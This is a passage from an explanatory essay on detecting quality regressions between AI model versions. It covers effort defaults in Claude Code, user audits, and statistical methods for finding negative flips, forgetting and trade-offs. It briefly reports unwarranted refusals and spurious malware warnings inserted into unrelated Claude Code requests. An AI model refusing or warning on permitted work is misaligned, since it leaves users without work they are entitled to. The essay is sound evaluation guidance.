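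In a comment on the forum Hacker News, Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that Claude Code had displayed a dialog box about the change, with a chance to opt out. Anthropic later made the setting more prominent, but most users stayed at medium effort. The default therefore shapes what most people think of a model, even if the setting is easy to change.

In this case, Anthropic knowingly chose a default that did slightly worse in its own tests. The company says that it never intentionally degrades its models, which may be true of the weights. When it reversed the decision, it set the default for Opus 4.7 to "xhigh", one level above high. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 2* quotes a user who complained about that default too, because it doubled the number of tokens used.

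### What users could and couldn't establish

Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, collected much better evidence than most users. She analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files first, and that its reasoning had become shallower (InfoQ, 2026).

Her audit is good evidence that Claude Code was behaving differently, and the symptoms closely matched Anthropic's later account. But it couldn't identify the cause, because lower effort, a fault that deleted earlier reasoning, and a model trained to reason less could all leave similar traces in a session file. Only Anthropic could compare when the symptoms appeared with its record of changes.

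The complaints about Opus 4.7 are harder to explain. Mowshowitz quotes Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, who said the model rarely seemed to reason about analysis, writing or research in the Claude app, and often gave worse answers than Opus 4.6. The technology executive Mikhail Parakhin found it "dramatically better" at coding but "dumber" at other tasks, because he couldn't get it to reason. Both reports are what one would expect if training for code had made the model worse at everything else.

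Sean Strong, a product manager at Anthropic, replied that the company had trained the model to decide when to reason and was still tuning this for the app. His answer implies that training was partly responsible, but not that the model had lost any ability. Kelsey Piper's authorship test suggests that it hadn't, at least on her task, since the model did better at maximum reasoning than in the app.

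Opus 4.7 had other problems at launch. For the model's first four days, Claude Code included the instruction to write less, and a bug inserted malware warnings into unrelated requests. One user thought Anthropic had set the app to low effort at first and then raised the setting. That would explain why the answers improved, but the user had no way to confirm it.

Counting complaints doesn't solve this problem. Maier (2026) notes in *Both Columns, One Vendor* that Claude Code users filed 35 reports of unwarranted refusals in April 2026, more than in any earlier month. But Claude Code was growing quickly, so the number of reports could have risen even if the rate of refusals hadn't, and the malware warnings may have caused some of them. Maier is still right that, in general, a company can change the quality of a model it hosts through controls that customers can't see.

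Tests that a company runs on its own users make individual reports even harder to interpret. In the same Hacker News comment, Cherny said that Anthropic would test high effort as the default for business customers. Two people using the same model on the same day could then get different results without either having changed a setting. Asking Claude about a decline doesn't help, because it has no special access to Anthropic's records. Axios reports that the analyst Patrick Moorhead did so and got a reply agreeing that Anthropic had reduced Claude's default reasoning, but that reply could have reflected only what people were already writing.

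### Cost pressure and benchmark pressure

A company that lowers effort to save money is responding to cost pressure, which would exist even if nobody published a benchmark. Friedman and others blame a different commercial pressure for worse models. Some of the cost pressure comes from customers. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic offered a choice of effort levels when it released Opus 5 in July 2026, amid businesses' concerns about expensive AI bills.

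A lab competing for a high benchmark score has a reason to let its model reason for as long as that helps, and many published scores come from the highest reasoning setting. Serving millions of people at that setting would be slow and expensive, so the lab has a reason to choose a lower one for its product. Users may then get worse answers than the published scores led them to expect. They can fairly complain that the scores were misleading, but the gap doesn't show that agentic training damaged the model.

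Benchmark competition could still contribute indirectly. A model that needs a lot of reasoning to win benchmarks costs more to run, which gives the lab a stronger reason to lower the model's default effort. Anthropic's accounts contain no evidence that this happened. Cost pressure can also affect training, and may have done so with GPT-6 Astra, which finished its work in fewer turns than its predecessor. Benchmark competition is therefore not necessarily the cause of a decline that remains at full effort.

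### A check to run before blaming training

Anyone who suspects a decline should first test the same version of the model at the same effort setting through the API, which lets developers send requests to the model directly. The tester needs prompts and results saved from before the suspected decline.

If the new API results match the old ones, the cause is probably in the app, such as its instructions or default effort. In March 2026, this check would have pointed to Claude Code instead of Opus 4.6, because none of Anthropic's three changes affected the API. If the API results have got worse, a server fault, as in August 2025, is a more likely cause than training, since a fixed version of a model should keep the same weights.

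Testers can look for a server fault by running the same model version through another cloud service. On Amazon Bedrock, the routing fault of 2025 never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google Cloud it affected less than 0.0004%.

A few prompts won't reliably reveal an intermittent fault. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, a tester needs about 370 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it affects 16%, about 18 requests are enough.

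The tasks also have to be difficult. In *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, Saxton (2026) ran one model three times each at low, medium and high effort, both on a program with eight planted faults and on a set of ten mathematics and counting problems. All 18 runs got full marks. High effort took about 50% longer than low effort on the code and a third longer on the problems. A tester who used only these tasks would wrongly conclude that lowering the effort did no harm.

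The same effort setting can mean different things in different models, which makes it harder to compare a new model with its predecessor. One user quoted by Mowshowitz suspected that "high" involved less reasoning in Opus 4.7 than in Opus 4.6. Testers should record how many tokens each model uses and try the highest setting as well as the default. For example, Opus 4.7's drop on MRCR is hard to blame on the effort setting because it occurred at maximum effort.

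## How to detect trade-offs between model versions

Once testers have ruled out a change in settings, they can compare the models themselves. They usually compare average scores, which can rise even when the new version fails at many things the old one could do. Testers have to compare both versions' results on each test item to find those losses, and someone has to run a training experiment to find the cause.

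### Sixty losses behind a two-point gain

Suppose that an old model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and its successor answers 820. A paired comparison of their answers might look like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The 60 questions that only the old version got right are negative flips. They make up 7.5% of the old version's successes (60 ÷ 800), even though the new version scored two points higher.

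McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results of this kind, uses only the 140 questions on which the versions differ. If the versions were equally good, each of those questions would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The test statistic is

χ² = (gains − losses)² ÷ (gains + losses) = 20² ÷ 140 ≈ 2.86

A value at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time (p ≈ 0.09), so the improvement isn't significant at the usual 5% level. It still helps to use a paired test, because a test that ignored the pairing would give a p-value of about 0.25.

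McNemar's test measures only the net change. With 60 gains and 60 losses, the statistic would be zero even if every loss were real. Testers should also run the test on each subject separately. If 30 of the losses but only 8 of the gains were on law questions, the statistic for law alone would be 12.7 (p ≈ 0.0004), and a lawyer would have good reason to keep the old version.

Gains and losses can cancel almost exactly. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on medical exam questions and tested it on four other tasks. Its answers changed from right to wrong on 3.56% of the test items and from wrong to right on 3.61%, so its average accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points.

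The losses can be much larger. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Version 0.3 of Mistral 7B scored 1.8 points higher than version 0.2 on competition mathematics, but it failed 248 (55.2%) of the 449 problems that version 0.2 had solved. The lowest negative flip rate in the study was 2.6%, for an update of Qwen on school mathematics.

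### Why testers should rerun the old model

A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so some negative flips don't reflect a lost ability. Testers can measure this variation by running the old model twice.

Suppose the old model in the example is run a second time and misses 50 of the 800 questions it got right the first time. Those 50 are negative flips between two runs of the same model, so the new version's 60 are little evidence of a loss. If the old model misses only 10 of the 800 on its second run, about 50 of the new version's 60 flips are probably real.

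One rerun shows roughly how many flips are noise, but not which ones. For that, testers need to run both versions several times on each question. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each to Llama 3 and 3.1, and to Qwen 2.5 and 3, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters. To decide which changes were real, Cacioli adapted a measure that clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has improved:

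reliable change index = (new share correct − old share correct) ÷ standard error of the difference

A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With the Llama models' standard error of 0.085, a question that dropped from nine correct answers out of ten to four would have an index of −5.9. A drop from nine to eight would give an index of −1.2 and count as unchanged.

| | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 → 3 |
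|---|---|---|
| Change in average score | +1.6 points | +2.8 points |
| Questions reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Subject with more losses than gains | Physics | Law |

Cacioli also compared the two Llama models using a single run of each. Of the 329 questions whose result changed, 83 (25%) showed no reliable change over ten runs. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes (42%), such as a question that the older model got right nine times out of ten and the newer model six.

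This method probably counts some noise as real change. It uses the same standard error for every question, including the many that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. For a question that a model gets right half the time, the difference in accuracy between two sets of ten runs has a standard deviation of about 0.22, but the method treats any difference above 0.17 as reliable for Llama. But many of the changes were much larger, and the median reliable change was 0.5 for Llama and 0.9 for Qwen.

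Agentic tests are harder to repeat because each attempt is long and expensive. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company runs each model only once on the 91 tasks in AA-Briefcase. Pairing is also less exact because, as *Reach or Solve?* (2026) notes, two checkpoints can start the same task and soon face different situations. In a household task, for example, one may carry the food to the wrong cabinet, so its later choices differ from the other's. A negative flip shows that the new version failed the task, but not which skill it lacked. Testers could learn more by also starting both versions from the same saved point partway through the task.

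### Forgetting at different stages of training

Multiple-choice tests have another source of noise, which is lucky guesses. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues estimate how many negative flips guessing would produce and subtract them:

flips from guessing = (1 − old accuracy) ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − new accuracy)

chance-adjusted forgetting = negative flips − flips from guessing, or zero if that is negative

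All quantities are shares of the whole test, and k is the number of options per question. A model that guesses among four options is wrong, on average, three times for every correct guess, so its correct guesses equal a third of its errors. The last term is the probability that the new version gets one of these correctly guessed questions wrong.

If the 1,000 questions in the example had four options each, the old version would have got about 6.7% of them right by luck (0.20 ÷ 3). The new version is wrong on 18%, so guessing would produce flips on 1.2% of the questions (0.067 × 0.18). Chance-adjusted forgetting is then 4.8% instead of 6%. In the researchers' own example, accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%. They report adjusted forgetting of about 6%, but their formula gives 8%.

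The adjustment assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random from all four options. A model that can rule out two options does neither, so the adjustment can't replace rerunning the old model.

Harmon and colleagues applied this measure to almost 30 combinations of models and training, using 12 public benchmarks. They counted gains with a matching formula. The table shows the range across models for each kind of training, as a percentage of all test items:

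| Training | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| Further pretraining on mathematics (one model) | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0 | 7.4–11.4 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | 5.4–21.4 | 6.7–15.4 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 |

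Instruction tuning teaches a base model to respond to requests. Forgetting was usually moderate, and larger models tended to forget less. Harmon and colleagues conclude that further training doesn't automatically erode what a model learned earlier.

The last row has the widest range, and the researchers found no single factor that explains it. Narrow training seems to be part of the reason. Two models trained heavily on reasoning about code forgot 14.9% and 17.7% of the items and gained 5.8% and 6.7%. Three OpenThinker models, trained on a broader mixture, forgot between 2.9% and 12.6% and gained between 5.3% and 9.7%. But the OpenThinker model that forgot least was also the largest of these five, so its size may be part of the reason it forgot less.

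INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, has the lowest figures in that row, with 1.3% forgotten and 1.4% gained. Its training seems to have hardly changed it, so these figures suggest that random variation in the answers accounts for little of the forgetting in the other large models, though smaller models may be less consistent.

Some of the forgetting was a failure to follow the required format. The models trained on code sometimes gave a number when the test required a letter, or put the answer inside a Python program. Shibaev and colleagues found similar errors in models trained to fix bugs. None of the training in the table taught models to act as agents, so these results are only indirect evidence about agentic training.

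### Predicting which answers will change

If testers could predict which correct answers an update would make wrong, they could check only those answers or send those questions to the old version. Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signs, including the new model's confidence in its answer and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. They judged each sign by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen other item. A sign no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

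No sign worked best on every type of task. Confidence was most useful on multiple-choice questions, while shifts in probability added more on code and difficult mathematics. Combining several signs that compare the two versions rarely did better than the best one alone.

These signs are also less useful in practice than they first appear. On one multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on just the questions the old model had answered correctly, but 0.59 to 0.63 on all questions. Users normally don't know which of the old model's answers were correct, so the lower scores are the realistic ones.

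In three trials, the researchers used shifts in probability to pick the riskiest 10% of questions and sent those to the old model. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points in the first trial, stayed the same in the second and rose by 1.8 points in the third. The old model corrected some of the new model's errors but got other questions wrong that the new model would have answered correctly. The third trial had only 164 programming problems, so even that gain could be due to chance.

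A lab therefore can't rely on a quick check of confidence or probabilities to find what an update has damaged. It has to test the abilities its users need. Outsiders usually have to test commercial models this way too, because most of these signs require access to a model's probabilities or internal activity. All the models in the study were small and answered without extended reasoning, so some signs may work better in larger models.

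### Suppressed abilities and lost abilities

A model that stops doing something may still be able to do it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (2026), Luo, Lee and colleagues studied this with small models and an artificial grammar. Each symbol in the grammar had several equivalent forms, much as a sentence can have several wordings. After a model had learned the grammar, the researchers continued training it on sequences that used only half of the forms.

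The model soon stopped producing the deleted forms. But when they appeared in its input, it still used them to predict the next symbol about as accurately as before, and its internal activity was nearly the same for a deleted form as for an equivalent one that remained. This ability began to decline only after orders of magnitude more training.

The model stopped producing the deleted forms after a time inversely proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. It lost the ability to interpret them after a time inversely proportional to the square of that rate. Halving the learning rate would double the first time and quadruple the second. Luo and colleagues found a similar gap in a model that learned two languages and then trained on only one.

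The experiments trained models to imitate examples and didn't use reinforcement learning on agentic tasks, so the timing may differ for agents. But they show that a lower score, especially after brief training, can mean that an ability is suppressed rather than lost.

Testers can check whether a model still has an ability it seems to have lost by trying a different prompt. Some of the code models in Harmon and colleagues' study seemed to have forgotten much less when the prompt included worked examples. Hahm and colleagues' web agent refused harmful requests again when the researchers made its answers begin with "I can't". If prompting fails, a developer can briefly retrain the model on the missing skill. If the model recovers after a few hundred examples, while a similar model without the skill needs many thousands, it had probably kept most of what the skill requires.

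The user gets a worse answer whether an ability is suppressed or lost. But a developer can often restore a suppressed ability with a better prompt or a little training, while restoring a lost one may require repeating a much longer stage of training.

### Losses within one agentic training run

Training can also undo agentic skills it produced earlier. *Agentic-OPD* (Bian, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions with a search tool, and saved 100 checkpoints. The last checkpoint solved 2,808 of the questions set aside for testing, but 4,553 of them, 62% more, could each be solved by at least three checkpoints.

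The 62% gap overstates how much the model forgot. If each of 100 checkpoints independently has a 5% chance of solving a question, the chance that at least three of them solve it is about 88%, even though no checkpoint was good at it. Real checkpoints from one run aren't independent, but the count still includes many questions that the model solved only occasionally.

The researchers could recover some of the missing skill, which is a better sign of real forgetting. They trained the best checkpoint to imitate earlier checkpoints, but only on questions where the earlier checkpoint did better. Average accuracy on seven search tests rose from 35.6% to 38.4% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 38.8% to 46.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

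A lab that compares only its first and last checkpoints can miss such losses. It also can't tell whether a difference between two training runs came from the training tasks or from where each run happened to stop. Testing several late checkpoints from each run would reduce this problem.

### Why skills can rise together and still trade off

Models that are good at agentic tasks are usually good at other things too. Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed the results of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation.

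Such figures may seem to rule out trade-offs, but they mostly reflect differences in overall strength between models. Suppose that two scores depend on a model's general strength, g, and on how much its developer emphasized coding, e:

coding = g + e and prose = g − e

If g and e vary independently, the correlation between the scores is

correlation = (variance of g − variance of e) ÷ (variance of g + variance of e)

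Suppose a model's coding score is g + e and its prose score is g − e, where g is general ability and e is the trade-off between the two skills. If g and e vary independently across models, with standard deviations of 10 and 3, the correlation between the scores is (100 − 9) ÷ (100 + 9), or about 0.83. A researcher comparing finished models would conclude that models better at coding also tend to be better at prose. But within one training run that leaves g unchanged, every point gained in coding lowers the prose score by a point.

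The correlation also depends on which models the researcher includes. If the models were so similar that g had a standard deviation of only 3, the correlation would be zero. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) shows how much model size alone contributes to the correlation between task scores. Across 4,395 open models, the average correlation between 19 reasoning tasks was 0.64. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. Differences in training data and methods probably explain some of the remaining correlation.

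Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a pattern in benchmark scores beyond overall strength. It uses principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component captured about half of the variation, and its largest weights were all positive, so it resembles general capability.

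The second component separated agentic skill from vision and mathematics. Its largest positive weights were on tests of office work (0.42) and computer use (0.37 and 0.35), and it had negative weights on tests of video understanding (−0.35), visual prediction (−0.28) and very difficult mathematics (−0.26). The five highest-scoring models were all from Anthropic, including three versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, hence the component's name, "Claudiness". GPT-5 scored lowest.

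In the second component, the agentic tests had weights of one sign and the vision and mathematics tests had the opposite sign. This grouping is informative, but negative weights alone aren't evidence of a trade-off. The method requires the second component to be mathematically independent of the first, so if the first has only positive weights, the second must have both positive and negative ones. The second component was also only borderline significant, and the benchmarks with the largest weights in it don't test prose or refusals.

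Later results suggest that any conflict between agentic skill and mathematics is avoidable. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models still did better at software engineering than their general scores would predict. But the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores, a smaller gap than in earlier models.

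Epoch AI gives two possible reasons why one component explains so much of the variation in scores. Models may have a single underlying ability that improves everything, or developers may be working separately on many abilities because customers want them all. If the second explanation is right, scores rise together only as long as labs keep funding work on each ability. If a lab stopped working on prose, its models' prose could fall behind, even if it had always improved alongside other skills.

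### Comparing two released versions

To compare model versions fairly, testers should list the tests they will run, the subjects they will analyze separately and the smallest decline they would consider important before anyone sees the results. The tests should cover prose, factual accuracy, long documents, instruction following and refusals, as well as agentic tasks. Testers should keep the same tests for several generations, even after a bad result, so that readers can still see a decline like Opus 4.7's on MRCR. They should also report each test separately, because revising an index can change a model's apparent lead, as it did for GPT-6 Astra.

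Both versions need the same scaffold, instructions and effort setting. Repeating part of the test on another day guards against a server fault. Estimating the noise requires at least one more run of the old version. In Cacioli's data, three runs per question were enough for a reliability of 0.90, where 1 means no noise.

The test also has to be large enough. If the two versions disagree on 14% of questions, as in the example at the start, testers need about 2,700 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point decline at the 5% significance level. A smaller test that finds no significant decline may have missed one. Publishing a confidence interval shows how large a decline is still plausible. In the example, the change was +2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to +4.3.

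Testing many abilities makes false alarms likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one shows a significant change is 64% even if nothing has changed. Holm's method corrects for this. Testers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 20, the next with 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. If the three smallest are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.03, the first two are significant because they are below their limits of 0.0025 and 0.0026, but the third is above its limit of 0.0028. These stricter limits require more questions. Detecting the two-point decline at a level of 0.0025 would take about 5,200.

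To evaluate prose, people should compare the two versions' answers blind and in random order. Detecting a true 60% preference for one version takes about 190 independent comparisons, and detecting a 55% preference takes about 780. The comparisons should cover many different prompts. Including some pairs in which both answers come from the same version shows whether judges favor whichever answer comes first. Judges should also read several answers to the same prompt from each version, to check whether the newer version's answers are less varied.

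### An experiment that separates the causes

To find the cause of a decline, a lab would train several copies of one checkpoint. That checkpoint must come from before any agentic training, which can begin during pretraining. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes a model whose developers introduced records resembling agents' work in the third of five pretraining stages. They also began training on longer texts in that stage, so comparing checkpoints from before and after it would not separate the effects of the two changes.

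Four copies would be enough to separate the main explanations. The writing scores below are invented:

| Copy | General post-training | Additional training | Writing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full | None | 60 |
| B | Full | Non-agentic tasks | 59 |
| C | Full | Agentic tasks | 56 |
| D | Half | Agentic tasks | 49 |

The one-point difference between A and B is the loss caused by training longer on other things. B and C get the same amount of additional training, so the three-point difference between them is interference from the agentic tasks in particular. The seven-point difference between C and D is neglect, because the lab gave D less general post-training, which here includes practice in writing.

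The lab should train each copy several times with different random seeds, since the same recipe can produce models with different strengths. It should also try several learning rates, because a high rate can cause damage that the lab would otherwise blame on the training task. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz trained a small model to classify the position that a text takes on an issue. At their lowest learning rate, accuracy on this task rose by 12.0 points, and the model kept 97.0% of its earlier correct answers on other tasks. At a rate 30 times higher, accuracy rose by only 9.7 points, and the model kept 82.2%.

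If copy C did lose some writing ability, the lab could train another copy with examples of older tasks mixed into the agentic training. In another experiment by the same researchers, this kind of rehearsal prevented losses on other tasks. Accuracy on the new task rose by about 28 points with or without rehearsal. On tasks that were in neither the new training nor the rehearsal, accuracy fell by 4.3 points without rehearsal and rose by 0.9 points with it.

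### What outsiders can test

| Step | Outsiders | The lab |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two released versions on the same items | Yes, while both are available | Yes |
| Repeat runs and arrange blind comparisons of prose | Yes | Yes |
| Try to restore an ability by prompting | Yes | Yes |
| Examine internal activity or retrain briefly | Only if the weights are public | Yes |
| Compare checkpoints from one training run | Only if the developer publishes them | Yes |
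| Train copies with and without agentic tasks | Usually only with small open models | Yes |

Outsiders can therefore detect a regression in a commercial model but usually can't determine its cause. Once the company withdraws the old version, they also can't rerun it to measure how much its answers vary, so they should save several answers to each prompt before then.

Labs already make some of the necessary comparisons. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a developer's report on its own small model, compares checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on six benchmarks, including mathematics, software engineering and agentic tasks. The later checkpoint was more accurate and used fewer tokens. But the developer chose the benchmarks, and the comparison covers the whole reinforcement learning stage, so it can't isolate the effect of training on agentic tasks.

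A lab could make such a comparison more convincing without publishing its weights. It could give outside testers temporary access to copies B and C, let them choose the tests in advance, and allow them to publish every result.
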